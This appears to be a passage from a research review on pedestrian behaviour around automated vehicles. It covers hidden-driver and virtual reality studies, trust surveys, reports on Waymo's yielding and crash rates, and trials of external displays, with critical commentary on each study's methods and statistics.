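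Most people noticed the distracted driver, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from a street where hardly anybody looked. But the driver's seat was never empty, and while about half the participants thought the car sometimes drove itself, the others may have assumed a careless person was driving.

### Attentive, distracted and absent drivers in virtual reality

The most detailed comparison is in *Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?* (Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Merat and colleagues probably summarised the same virtual reality experiment in 2019, so the two accounts should not count as separate evidence. Twenty people aged 18 to 33 wore headsets and stood beside a virtual single-lane, one-way street. Two cars approached at 30 km/h, 3.5 or 5.5 seconds apart, and participants crossed between them if they felt safe.

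The second car had an attentive driver, a driver looking at his phone, or nobody inside. The attentive driver looked straight ahead and never at the participant, so the experiment did not test eye contact. In half the trials the second car kept its speed. In the other half it began braking 32.5 metres from the participant and stopped 2.5 metres away. The paper gives the braking rate as 8.3, but that is the car's speed in metres per second, and the distances imply gentle braking at about 1.2 m/s².

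The three drivers, two gaps and two kinds of motion made 12 scenarios, and each participant completed each one nine times, for 108 trials. Equipment failure reduced this to 72 trials for two participants.

Everyone crossed every time the car yielded, whatever the driver was doing. When it did not yield, the odds of crossing in a 3.5-second gap were 8% of the odds in a 5.5-second gap. At that ratio, someone who took four in five of the longer gaps would take about one in four of the shorter ones. Participants crossed slightly more often when the driver was distracted or absent, but the difference was not significant.

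According to the paper's abstract, people set off sooner in front of a distracted driver, but according to its discussion, they set off later. In the statistical results, the direction of the effect depended on whether the car yielded. Participants started about 0.07 seconds later than with an attentive driver when it yielded, and about 0.03 seconds sooner when it did not, though the second difference was not significant. For comparison, when the car yielded, shortening the gap from 5.5 to 3.5 seconds delayed the start by about three seconds, because people then tended to wait for the car to stop.

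With no driver, the average safety margin was 0.08 seconds smaller, a time in which a car doing 30 km/h covers about 67 centimetres. The difference was statistically significant across all trials combined. In the trials where the car did not yield, when a smaller margin would have been most dangerous, the difference was only 0.01 seconds and was not significant. Having a driver in the car made no difference to how long people took to walk across.

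Participants gave very different answers when the researchers later showed them pictures of the three situations and asked how safe it would be to cross. On a seven-point scale, with higher scores meaning safer, they rated the attentive driver 5.7, the empty car 4.0 and the distracted driver 3.0. Their ratings of how easily they could cross varied less, at 5.6, 5.0 and 4.6 respectively.

The statistical test of these ratings seems to have counted each person's answers up to nine times, once for each repetition of the trials, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The differences in perceived safety are large enough to remain statistically significant if each person is counted once, but the gap between 5.6 and 5.0 may not be.

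To help participants see who was in the car before they had to decide, the team removed the glass from its windows, which prevented reflections. Everyone said afterwards that they had noticed all three conditions. In a separate test at the end, participants pressed a button as soon as they saw a driver. On average, the car was then 34 metres away and would have reached them 4.1 seconds later, though individual distances ranged from 10 to 75 metres.

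In the shorter gap, the second car was about 29 metres away when the first had passed, so a typical participant could have seen the driver before setting off. In the longer gap it was 46 metres away, and the driver would have come into view more than a second later. If participants were using the driver to decide, the driver should have affected their decisions more in the shorter gap, but Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found no sign of this. Participants may have looked less carefully during the main trials than in the test, where spotting the driver was their only task.

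### Comparing the results

| Experiment | People and place | Noticed the missing or distracted driver | Behaviour | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothenbücher and colleagues | 67, Stanford campus | 80% of 30 interviewed | Two walked round the car | Mostly positive, with some unease |
| Habibovic and colleagues | 13, street in Gothenburg | – | Less willing to cross if driver inattentive | Calmer with eye contact |
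| Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues | 24, closed road | 83% | No significant change in critical gap | No significant change in stress |
| Moore and colleagues | Everyday traffic | Some did not | All crossed | Some were surprised |
| Li and others | 130, Netherlands | – | Looking time changed | – |
| Nuñez Velasco and colleagues | 20, virtual reality | All | No significant change in decision to cross | Less safe if driver distracted or absent |
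| Berge and colleagues | 37 cyclists, Delft campus | 30% unprompted | Slowed more when told to look for a driver | Curious, but generally safe |
| Harkin and colleagues | Junction in Munich | 18.7% identified the car as automated | Started sooner, turned heads more | No less safe |

Berge and colleagues also cite Faas and Baumann (2021), who hid their driver in a seat costume too, as evidence that an empty seat makes people feel less safe. In Berge's interviews, many cyclists said they felt safer with a driver, although most felt safe either way because the car was so slow.

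### Why people feel less safe but still cross

A pedestrian can feel less safe in front of an empty car and still have good reason to cross. As in the earlier worked example, the driver matters most when the car's motion is uninformative. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues had participants rate pictures, which do not show whether a car is slowing. When the participants crossed the virtual street, they could see the whole approach. They may have given the driver the same weight both times, but had more information about the car's motion when they crossed.

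Crossing is also a yes-or-no decision. Once a pedestrian is sure enough to step out, a look from the driver may make her feel better without changing what she does. Researchers can detect this effect by asking pedestrians to rate how they feel, but not by counting crossings.

A pedestrian's feeling of safety may also reflect what would happen if something went wrong. If she tripped, an attentive driver could brake, but a driver looking at his phone might not. She could therefore reasonably give the distracted driver a low safety rating and still cross in front of him when the gap was long enough. This may be why the distracted driver was rated lower than the empty car, whose software might at least detect her.

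The way researchers ask the question also affects the answers. Someone who sees pictures of three drivers, one after another, can tell that the researchers are interested in the driver. Participants in the joystick experiment reported similar stress whichever version of the car they met, but later said that its appearance had influenced them. The influence may have been too small for the team to measure, or the participants may have just assumed it was there.

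In some experiments pedestrians behave differently, mostly in ways that are easy to miss. They look for longer, turn their heads more, or start to cross at a slightly different moment. In Munich these behaviours changed but how safe people said they felt did not, so behaviour can be a more sensitive measure than ratings.

### Whether the experiments could have missed an effect

Small samples are a reason to doubt a finding of no difference. In the virtual reality experiment, given the statistical uncertainty, the odds of crossing in front of an empty car could be anywhere from 17% lower to 84% higher than with an attentive driver. Someone who crosses half the time with an attentive driver might therefore cross between 45% and 65% of the time with none. A large drop in crossing is unlikely, at least among young adults in a headset. The joystick experiment measured each person only once in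 each scenario, so it could more easily miss a modest effect. In a larger study, *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues filmed 520 people around a hidden-driver car, but the car carried displays.

In virtual reality, participants met each kind of driver up to 36 times, by which point the empty seat was hardly new, and it still made no significant difference to whether they crossed. This makes it less likely that novelty hid the effect of a missing driver by making people bold enough to walk in front of the car just to see it up close. At Stanford, some people did take photos of the car, and one forgave it for creeping forward because automated cars were "a really interesting concept". Novelty better explains the extra looking in the Netherlands and Munich.

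Some of the pedestrians may have crossed confidently because they had the right of way. Cars leaving the Stanford car park had to stop, and Moore and colleagues tested their car at a crosswalk. A pedestrian who expects nearly every car to stop needs little reassurance from the driver. But right of way cannot explain why the driver also made little difference on the virtual street, which had no marked crossing and where half the cars did not yield.

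Prompting people about the driver would tend to exaggerate the driver's importance. The priming studies mentioned earlier suggest this, and the cyclists in Delft slowed down more when they had to look for a driver. Without prompting, people may behave as usual only because they don't notice that the driver is missing. But participants in virtual reality did notice, as did most of those in the joystick experiment, so their results are the best evidence that people can know the driver is distracted or absent and still cross much as before.

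The car's clear braking is the most convincing explanation for why the driver's absence mattered so little. When the virtual car yielded, it slowed steadily to a complete stop, and everyone crossed in all three driver conditions. Any effect could therefore appear only in the timing of the crossing, which barely changed. Harkin, in *Interaction at Intersections*, makes the related point that research on motion cues in general comes largely from relatively simple manoeuvres.

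The driver seemed to matter more when the car's motion was harder to interpret. The two people who walked round the Stanford car did so after it had stopped and started again. The pedestrians in Gothenburg who turned to face a stationary car cared whether the driver was looking at them. In the online videos by Onkhar and colleagues, the driver's gaze affected how safe people felt mainly when the car was braking or stationary.

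None of these experiments is conclusive. The Stanford team varied the car's motion but not the driver, and the Gothenburg team asked people whether they would cross but did not have them cross. The Delft researchers chose a slow, ambiguous approach for their car and tested it on cyclists with and without a visible driver. Once the cyclists were looking for a driver, they slowed down by similar amounts whether or not they could see one. But the car stopped short of the cycle path on every lap, so after one or two laps the cyclists had good reason to expect it to stop again.

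## What pedestrians expect of a car that drives itself

A pedestrian who sees an empty driver's seat learns that software is driving the car. She may believe the software will always stop for her, or worry that it hasn't detected her.

These two beliefs affect crossing in opposite ways. A pedestrian who expects the car to stop may step into a gap that is too short, without waiting to see it brake. One who fears that it hasn't detected her may refuse a gap she would normally take, or wait until the car has stopped. If some people become bolder and others more cautious, an experiment could find no average difference between an empty car and an ordinary one. This may partly explain why hidden-driver studies found such small effects.

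### Trust and doubt about the software

*A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* (Schwartz and Gronier, 2025) reports that both beliefs came up in two online focus groups with 14 French-speaking adults. Some participants expected automated cars to keep to speed limits, give way to pedestrians and anticipate danger better than human drivers do. One wondered whether pedestrian crossings would still be necessary in 30 years, since the cars would have to recognise people anywhere. But participants also worried about software faults, hacking and cars that failed to detect pedestrians. They doubted that a car could always anticipate people's actions, such as a child suddenly throwing a ball into the road.

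The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their willingness to cross in front of a fully automated car. Their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.94 on a seven-point scale, and ten of the 14 participants scored below the midpoint. The discussions took place in April 2021, so most of these opinions probably came from what people had heard about automated cars rather than from encountering one.

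Larger surveys suggest that trust makes people more willing to cross. According to Ye and colleagues, Zhao and others (2022) surveyed 493 people in Australia about risky crossing situations and found that they were more willing to cross in front of automated cars than human-driven ones, and considered it less risky. In a Chinese survey of 589 people by Feng and others (2024), those who trusted automated cars more were more willing to cross in front of them.

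The Australian result seems to conflict with the virtual reality experiment, in which people rated an empty car as less safe than one with an attentive driver but safer than one with a distracted driver. People who think of human drivers in general may have careless ones in mind, which can make software look good by comparison. Neither survey measured what people did on a street.

### Playing chicken with an automated vehicle

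If a car always yields, pedestrians can learn to walk in front of it whenever they like, and on a busy street it may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A simple calculation shows why the pedestrian's confidence matters so much. She gains by going first if

chance that the car doesn't yield × cost of a collision < cost of waiting

Suppose a pedestrian would lose five seconds by waiting and would give up a million seconds (about 12 days) to avoid a collision. She should then step out only if the chance of the car failing to yield is below one in 200,000, so being fairly sure that it will yield isn't nearly enough. But if she believes that the car cannot fail to yield, her expected loss from a collision is zero and she should always go first, however bad a collision would be.

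In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a possible solution, a vehicle that sometimes does not give way. Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a small automated vehicle with a safety passenger on board. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second. Participants had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to a quarter to a third of their usual walking speed.

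Whenever the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to reach the same point at about the same time, the software chose at random between full speed and half speed every half-second, using probabilities from a game-theory model called Sequential Chicken. In this model, each side becomes more likely to slow down as the two get closer, but there is always some chance that neither does. Participants read in their instructions that the vehicle might let them pass or try to pass in front of them. If the safety passenger had to stop the vehicle to protect them, they would count as "dead" and the crossing would fail.

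The researchers recorded 572 contested moments, in which the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these, and the vehicle in 43%. Each of the 540 crossings could include several contested moments or none, so these percentages are not shares of crossings. The researchers also moved the vehicle's starting point closer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost. This produced more close contests but also pushed the results towards an even split, so the 57% doesn't show how often pedestrians would win on a street.

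The vehicle hit nobody, but the safety passenger made three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had deliberately been testing the passenger and wouldn't have been so aggressive without one. They did depend on the passenger, because the researchers had removed pedestrians from the images the vehicle used to avoid obstacles, and the game model could only slow the vehicle down, not stop it.

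These three incidents show that some people will test a vehicle if they are confident that something will stop it in time. In this case they relied on a human, but a pedestrian who trusts a car's automatic braking could reason the same way. The experiment had no human-driven vehicle for comparison, so it doesn't show that people are more willing to test a vehicle driven by software than one driven by a person.

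Participants' behaviour best fitted a model in which a collision was only as bad as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox think this surprisingly low value may reflect the slow speeds and the presence of the safety passenger. The model also counts a near miss as a collision, and people may not mind a near miss with a vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second. The value is therefore a poor guide to how pedestrians would behave in front of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour.

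People have tested cars on public roads too. In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* described a video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab. The car stopped, and he kept trying to provoke a reaction. A Jeep got stuck behind the Cybercab and had to change lanes. Such a test can also endanger people in other vehicles, though one video can't show how common this is.

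### A crosswalk where Waymo cars often didn't stop

In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, wrote that Waymo robotaxis often failed to yield to him at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how Fowler would step onto the crosswalk, look at the car and wait to see whether it would stop. In one week he recorded more than a dozen cars that didn't stop.

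Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* reports that Fowler tried to cross in front of Waymo cars more than 20 times, and they stopped about three times in ten. He couldn't work out why. Putting one foot out or crossing with another person worked only sometimes, but he could make a car stop by darting into the street.

Waymo told Fowler that its software checks for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward movement, and takes into account how fast and how close other vehicles are. A car might not stop if the cars beside it weren't yielding. The company didn't admit breaking any law, but said it could improve how its cars interact with pedestrians. Phil Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the cars should stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road at a marked crosswalk, which might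 encourage human drivers to stop too.

Fowler's figure is similar to the rates for human drivers at uncontrolled intersections, which were 40% in Minnesota and 16% in Milwaukee. With so few attempts, the true rate at his crosswalk could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* points out that the road had a 35 mph limit and that many human drivers in the video didn't stop either. Fowler's experience contradicts the belief that a driverless car will always yield, but it doesn't show that Waymo cars yielded less often than other traffic.

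Waymo's explanation suggests how people could keep either belief about driverless cars even after encountering them. A pedestrian who doubts that the car has detected her stands still and waits for it to brake. The software may predict from her stillness that she isn't about to cross, so the car drives past, which seems to confirm her doubt. A bolder pedestrian steps forward, the car stops, and she draws the dangerous conclusion that it always will.

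### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has since changed how its cars drive to make them "confidently assertive", according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by Human Progress. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said this was necessary in busy San Francisco because cars that are too passive become disruptive. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* notes that the cars had been known for years as overly polite.

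WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car creep forward at a crosswalk before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo says that assertive driving helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable. A creeping car is hard for a pedestrian to interpret, especially with nobody at the wheel, though Waymo's claim may be true for other drivers, who are used to cars edging forward.

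A car that stops too readily can also confuse people. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) summarises earlier research based on social media videos of self-driving cars. The cars often stopped for no obvious reason, so other road users couldn't tell whether they were yielding. Some seemed to wait for another car and then set off just as it did, leaving both briefly stuck. A pedestrian has the same problem with such a car, and she may conclude that it stops for no reason or that it is waiting for her.

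Pedestrians' expectations can change as they get used to the cars. A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides in San Francisco in June 2023 and noticed that pedestrians kept well clear, apparently unsure whether the car would slow at a crosswalk. San Francisco residents have since had several years to get used to Waymos, but in other cities the cars are new. When Waymo came to San Antonio in March 2026, the City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) raised the question of how people should deal with a car that has no driver to make eye contact with. People who learned to expect the cautious cars of 2023 may also misjudge the more assertive ones.

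### Automated cars in street recordings

Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, looked for pedestrian hesitation in overhead recordings of four intersections with traffic lights in Washington, DC. They counted a case whenever a pedestrian set off, slowed down and then sped up again while a car was turning left within 15 metres. They found 23 cases, 14 with human-driven cars and nine with automated ones.

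The nine cases are a lot, given that the recordings contain only 28 tracks of automated cars, half of them incomplete. That is about one hesitation for every three tracks. But to compare this rate with that of human drivers, we would need to know how many human-driven cars turned left near a pedestrian.

Elayan and Kontar suggest that pedestrians hesitated because the automated cars kept a steady speed, which may have looked like a refusal to yield, whereas human drivers often slowed visibly near the stop line. Across all the recordings, however, automated cars tended to brake earlier and more smoothly. Both could be true if pedestrians didn't notice the gentle braking, which is hard to detect. In that case, they may have been reacting to the car's motion rather than to its being automated.

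In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used recordings from six US cities to compare pedestrians' close encounters with a self-driving test car and with ordinary cars. They trained one simulated pedestrian on each kind of encounter. The one trained on encounters with the test car reacted sooner, crossed more slowly, and yielded more often. This suggests caution, although walking slowly could also mean feeling at ease.

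The differences in yielding and in the rate of dangerous conflicts come from encounters the models generated, not from observed behavior. The test car also carried conspicuous sensors and may have driven differently from the other traffic. If people were more cautious around it, they could have been responding to its appearance, its driving or their beliefs about its software.

*Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) examines what people do once they have started to cross. The data cover 137 adults who crossed away from intersections in front of a sensor-equipped car in Boston or Singapore. The researchers split these adults' movements into 1,875 one-second steps and used a model to predict whether each person would speed up or slow down.

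Pedestrians tended to speed up when the car's image was growing quickly, perhaps to get out of its way. They also tended to speed up when a collision threatened from in front and to slow down when one threatened from behind. The relative speed of car and pedestrian mattered less. But the model's predictions were right only 58% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "slow down".

One reason may be how the researchers defined the two choices. They divided the distance a person covered in a second by the distance expected at their current speed, and counted any ratio above 0.99 as speeding up. Someone walking at a steady pace has a ratio of 1, so they were counted as speeding up. The sample also left out everyone who decided not to cross and included no ordinary cars for comparison, so it can't show whether people behaved differently because they thought the car was automated.

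### An automated shuttle in Chemnitz

Researchers can separate the effect of pedestrians' beliefs about the software from that of the vehicle's motion by changing what people think is controlling the vehicle. Teams from Chemnitz University of Technology and the Technical University of Berlin did this with a shuttle on the Chemnitz campus in July and August 2026. According to idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), the shuttle approached participants at different speeds and appeared to be controlled by an automated system, a driver on board or a remote driver.

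In the first results, released in October without figures or sample sizes, the type of control had no significant effect on how people experienced the encounter. They generally found it safe and comfortable, though slightly less so at higher speeds. In a second study, the researchers varied how the shuttle braked and how far away it stopped, and both substantially affected participants' ratings.

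This supports the view that motion matters more than who or what is driving. But participants in a university experiment can reasonably assume that the organisers won't let a shuttle hit them, whatever is controlling it, while someone who meets a robotaxi unexpectedly can't. Also, the published results describe how people experienced the encounter, not whether they stepped out in front of the shuttle.

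### Crash rates and pedestrians' expectations

A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rates were lower than those of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Streetsblog SF (2026) adds that the smaller difference in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Waymo (2026) reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, based on its own analysis of more than 270 million miles.

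These figures make it reasonable for a pedestrian to believe that a Waymo car is less likely to hit her than an ordinary car is. They don't show whether it will let her cross, because a car can fail to yield without hitting anyone, as the cars that drove past Fowler did. The figures also don't measure how well pedestrians understand the cars. Someone who distrusts a robotaxi and waits for it to pass can't add to its crash rate, and the rate could be low even if pedestrians cross recklessly, provided the cars brake well enough to make up for it.

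A car can also detect a pedestrian, brake and still hit her. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's account in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the child stepped out from behind an SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. A car braking hard from 6 mph stops in about half a metre, so detecting the child slightly sooner might have been enough to avoid the collision. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation into the cause.

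Crash rates don't include close calls. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found several new problems with robotaxis, including close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. People may also disagree about what counts as a close call. In late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father, and a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her. Her father said the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo said it wouldn't have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Even if Waymo was right, her father couldn't have known that as the car approached.

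## Signals that stand in for the driver

External displays, which researchers call external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), use lights, text, symbols or artificial eyes on the outside of a car to signal to people nearby. Designers often propose them as a replacement for a driver's eye contact and gestures, so trials of these displays also test whether losing those cues affects pedestrians. If it does, a display that gives pedestrians the information they used to get from a driver's look should change how they cross.

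A test of whether a display stands in for the driver needs to include a car with a visible driver for comparison. If people cross sooner in front of an empty car with a display than in front of one without, the display may have replaced something the driver provided, or it may have given them information that drivers never gave.

### What a display can replace

| What the display shows | Nearest equivalent from a driver | What the pedestrian still doesn't know |
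|---|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | Seeing who, if anyone, is at the wheel | Whether the car has detected her or will stop |
| The car has detected her | The driver looks at her | Whether it will stop |
| The car is yielding | The driver waves her across | Whether cars in other lanes will stop |

Most designs concentrate on showing that the car is yielding. A 2020 review by Dey and others put the share at 97%, according to *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025).

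A reliable yielding display is much stronger evidence than a driver's look. In the earlier worked example, a look raised the probability of yielding from 50% to 75%. Suppose a display lights up on 99% of the cars that will yield and on 1% of those that won't. Seeing it would raise the probability from 50% to 99%. Pedestrians could therefore respond strongly to such a display even if they had never paid much attention to drivers.

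### Five versions of the same car

In *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, 60 people aged 18 to 27 watched videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h on a two-lane road with no marked crossing. They pressed a key when they felt it was safe to cross. In half the videos the car began to brake after three seconds and stopped 4 metres away about five seconds later, and in the rest it kept its speed.

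The car had a visible driver in one version and an empty driver's seat in the other four. Of those four, one had no additions, one had text identifying the car as automated, one had the text and a radar unit on the roof, and one had the text, the radar and a display in the grille. The display showed a pulsing cyan pedestrian when the car was yielding and a flashing car icon when it wasn't.

When the car yielded, participants pressed the key after an average of 7.5 seconds if it had the display and about 8.6 seconds if it didn't. With the display, the average decision came just before the car stopped, rather than just after. Participants rated the yielding car's message as clearer with the display, at 8.7 out of 9, compared with 7.1 to 7.5 for the other versions.

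Participants' times for the car with a driver and the plain empty car differed by about a hundredth of a second. Removing the driver had not slowed them, so the display must have helped by adding something this driver did not provide. But the driver sat still and did not look at the pedestrian or gesture, so a more expressive driver might have sped people up too.

The display also showed the cyan pedestrian only on cars that stopped. Each participant saw it five times in the main trials, which was enough to learn that they could rely on it.

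Afterwards, participants rated the importance of each cue out of 5. Yielding, speed and distance scored between 4.3 and 4.6, above the text at 4.05, the display at 3.82 and the presence of a driver at 3.22. The paper concludes that motion cues scored higher than every explicit cue, but time to arrival, also a motion cue, scored 3.80, slightly below the display and clearly below the text. The ratings are also a poor guide to behaviour, because the text scored higher than the display but made no difference to when people decided to cross.

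### A light strip in Sweden

Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, tested a strip of lights at the top of the windscreen. The middle of the strip was lit whenever the car was in automated mode. The light spread outwards when the car was about to yield, pulsed slowly while it waited, and shrank back to the middle when it was about to drive off.

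The team wanted the strip to show what the car would do next, because pedestrians can already see what it is doing now. The team decided against telling pedestrians when to cross, because another vehicle that the car had not detected might put them in danger.

The team hid the driver to make the car seem automated. Nine pedestrians encountered it at a zebra crossing and another 24 in a car park, where the team left out the "waiting" signal. The second group also encountered a conventional vehicle, a comparison that many trials of displays lack. They felt significantly less safe with the automated car without the strip than with either the conventional vehicle or the automated car with the strip.

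This is what we would expect if the strip restored a feeling of safety that people had lost with the driver. In earlier experiments, though, people felt less safe without an attentive driver but crossed much as before, so the strip could fully restore that feeling without changing when anyone crosses. Participants had also taken a short training course on the signals, and a pedestrian who has never seen the strip might not know what a spreading light means.

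### Eyes and a smile in Nottingham

Large and colleagues tested three displays on a Nissan Leaf with a hidden driver, on a University of Nottingham route with three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. The car drove cautiously and always gave way. A researcher in the back seat, posing as a passenger, changed the displays by hand.

The most human display was a face on the front of the bonnet. Its eyes moved from side to side until the car reached a waiting pedestrian, then stopped on that person's side. The face smiled, and a speech bubble appeared with the words "I am giving way". A plainer one showed a picture of a car and the words "giving way". The third was a single abstract "eye", a light on a strip above the windscreen that scanned the road, narrowed when it found a pedestrian, and blinked to show that the car was yielding. For comparison, the team also drove the car with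 all the displays off.

Almost all of the 520 pedestrians filmed crossed in front of the car. Four crossed behind it, three when it displayed a face and one when it displayed nothing. With no display, 98 of 99 people crossed in front, so a display could hardly have increased that share.

People who saw the face looked at the car for an average of 2.9 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds when there was no display, and took 8.5 seconds to cross instead of 7.6. Large and colleagues attributed the slower crossings to curiosity, and some people stopped to take photographs. But the team gave each display the same amount of time on the road, and 276 of the 520 people saw the face, so it may have been out when the campus was busier. That could also explain the slower crossings, because people tend to walk more slowly in a crowd.

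Sixty-four pedestrians completed a survey. Thirty-three believed the car was driving itself, and 20 weren't sure. Of the 43 who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed the display before they decided, and 10 said it had influenced them. About 80% of respondents named the car's speed, distance or position as the most important information in their decision, and 16% named the display. But when asked what they would expect a future automated vehicle to communicate, most wanted an explicit signal, such as a gesture, a light or a sound.

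Fifteen of the 18 people who answered questions about the single eye found its message unclear, while 15 of 23 found the face clear. This may be because the eye's gaze shows a pedestrian only that the car has detected her. Like a driver's look, it leaves her unsure whether the car will yield. The blink was meant to signal that it would, but nobody had told pedestrians what a blink meant. The face came with a written message, so its eyes may have contributed little to its clarity. Nearly as many people found the picture of a car clear (14 of 23), and slightly more trusted it (16 of 23, compared with 12 for the face).

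The eye was on the windscreen strip, while the other two displays used a larger panel on the bonnet. People may have found the eye unclear partly because it was harder to see. The trial therefore doesn't show whether lifelike eyes would work without text.

Sixty-three people gestured at the car, mostly to thank it. They did so as often when it had no display as when it had a face (9% in both cases). Some may have thought there was a driver, and others may have waved out of habit.

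### When the display and the motion disagree

A pedestrian who trusts a display may stop checking whether the car is slowing down. Lee and Domeyer describe a virtual reality experiment by Lau and others (2024) that compared no display, a fixed display showing that the car was automated, and a changing display that also showed when the car was yielding. People set off earliest with the changing display and trusted it most.

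In some trials the changing display signalled yielding but the vehicle kept going, and three of the 31 participants crossed unsafely. No one crossed unsafely when a non-yielding vehicle had the fixed display or no display. Three people are too few to rule out chance, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. Still, the result makes sense, because a signal that leads people to start crossing before a car has stopped can also lead them to cross when the car isn't going to stop.

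Even an accurate display can mislead someone who misreads it. In the experiment with five exteriors, slightly more people crossed in front of the car that kept its speed when it had the flashing icon, although the icon was meant to show that the car wouldn't yield. Some may have taken any flashing symbol as permission to cross.

Lau, Nguyen and colleagues tested displays on a real vehicle. People again trusted a changing display more than a fixed one or none, and they felt safer and more trusting when the vehicle also yielded early. When a car starts braking early, a pedestrian can check the display against the car's motion before stepping off the pavement.

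### Displays in more than one lane

Most trials have one car and one pedestrian. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross two lanes of automated cars in virtual reality while a headset tracked their eyes. The cars approached at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In every trial, the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other didn't.

The cars in each lane had no display, showed a description of their motion ("Braking" or "Driving"), or showed an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). Each person saw all nine combinations twice, once with each lane yielding, for a total of 18 trials.

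| Cars with displays | Average wait before crossing | Average safety margin in the near lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| One lane only | 7.6 to 9.5 s | 1.7 to 2.0 s |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 s | 1.2 to 1.9 s |

Displays in one lane made people start crossing sooner but left them a smaller safety margin. Displays in both lanes made them start later, and their margins were still smaller than with no displays. Since only one lane yielded, two sets of displays always gave conflicting messages, such as "Walk" on the near cars and "Stop" on the far ones. The longer waits may come more from this conflict than from the number of displays. Pedestrians on a real street would face the same conflict whenever one lane stopped and the next didn't.

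Displays also led participants to look more at the far lane. Before crossing, they spent 17% of their car-watching time on the far lane when no car had a display, 27% when only the far cars displayed instructions, and 34% when only the far cars displayed descriptions. Ye and colleagues call this distraction, but pedestrians also need to watch the far lane because they have to cross it. In their statistical model, serious conflicts, defined as those with a safety margin under 1.5 seconds, were more frequent in the near lane when participants spent more time looking at far-lane cars. They were less frequent in the far lane when participants spent a larger share of their display-watching time on far-lane displays.

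Displays "misled" up to 53% of participants when the far cars yielded and displayed "Walk" while the near cars, which had no display, kept going. The figure was 11% when the far cars displayed "Braking" instead. The researchers counted people as misled if they spent less time looking at the cars that weren't yielding, and less time waiting for them, than thresholds taken from trials without a potentially misleading display, so a misled person could still cross safely. The measure does seem to be related to danger, though, because the odds of a serious conflict in the near lane were about five times as high for people misled in this way.

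Instructions sometimes misled fewer people than descriptions did. When the near cars yielded and both lanes had displays, "Braking" on the near cars misled about 30% of people, compared with 4% for "Walk". Participants also found instructions more useful and satisfying.

The experimenters had told participants to pay attention to any information on the vehicles, so people on a real street might look at the displays less. The participants were all young adults, and the cars were slow. The percentages may not hold elsewhere, but a pedestrian on any wide road could see "Walk" on one car and assume it is safe to cross another lane where no car is stopping.

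### Cyclists, drivers and older pedestrians

Cars cannot easily have a separate display for each kind of road user. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single design could serve several kinds in *eHMI for All*. Forty people took the roles of a pedestrian, a cyclist and the driver of an ordinary car in virtual reality simulators. The automated car had either no display or a band of light on all four sides that pulsed when the car was yielding. Some scenes had bystanders at the roadside, and in others another road user crossed the participant's path.

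In all three roles, people felt safer with the light band, trusted the car more and found the task less mentally demanding. The benefits were similar across roles on every measure except usability. Lee and Domeyer describe a less uniform result from Brill and others (2024), who used pictures in an online questionnaire. Displays made both pedestrians and cyclists feel more secure, but made only pedestrians more willing to cross.

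Colley and colleagues studied only cars that yielded, arguing that displays help most when a car starts to slow down, because it could be yielding, being cautious or hesitating. That choice is reasonable, but with no cars that kept going, the experiment couldn't show whether participants trusted the light too much.

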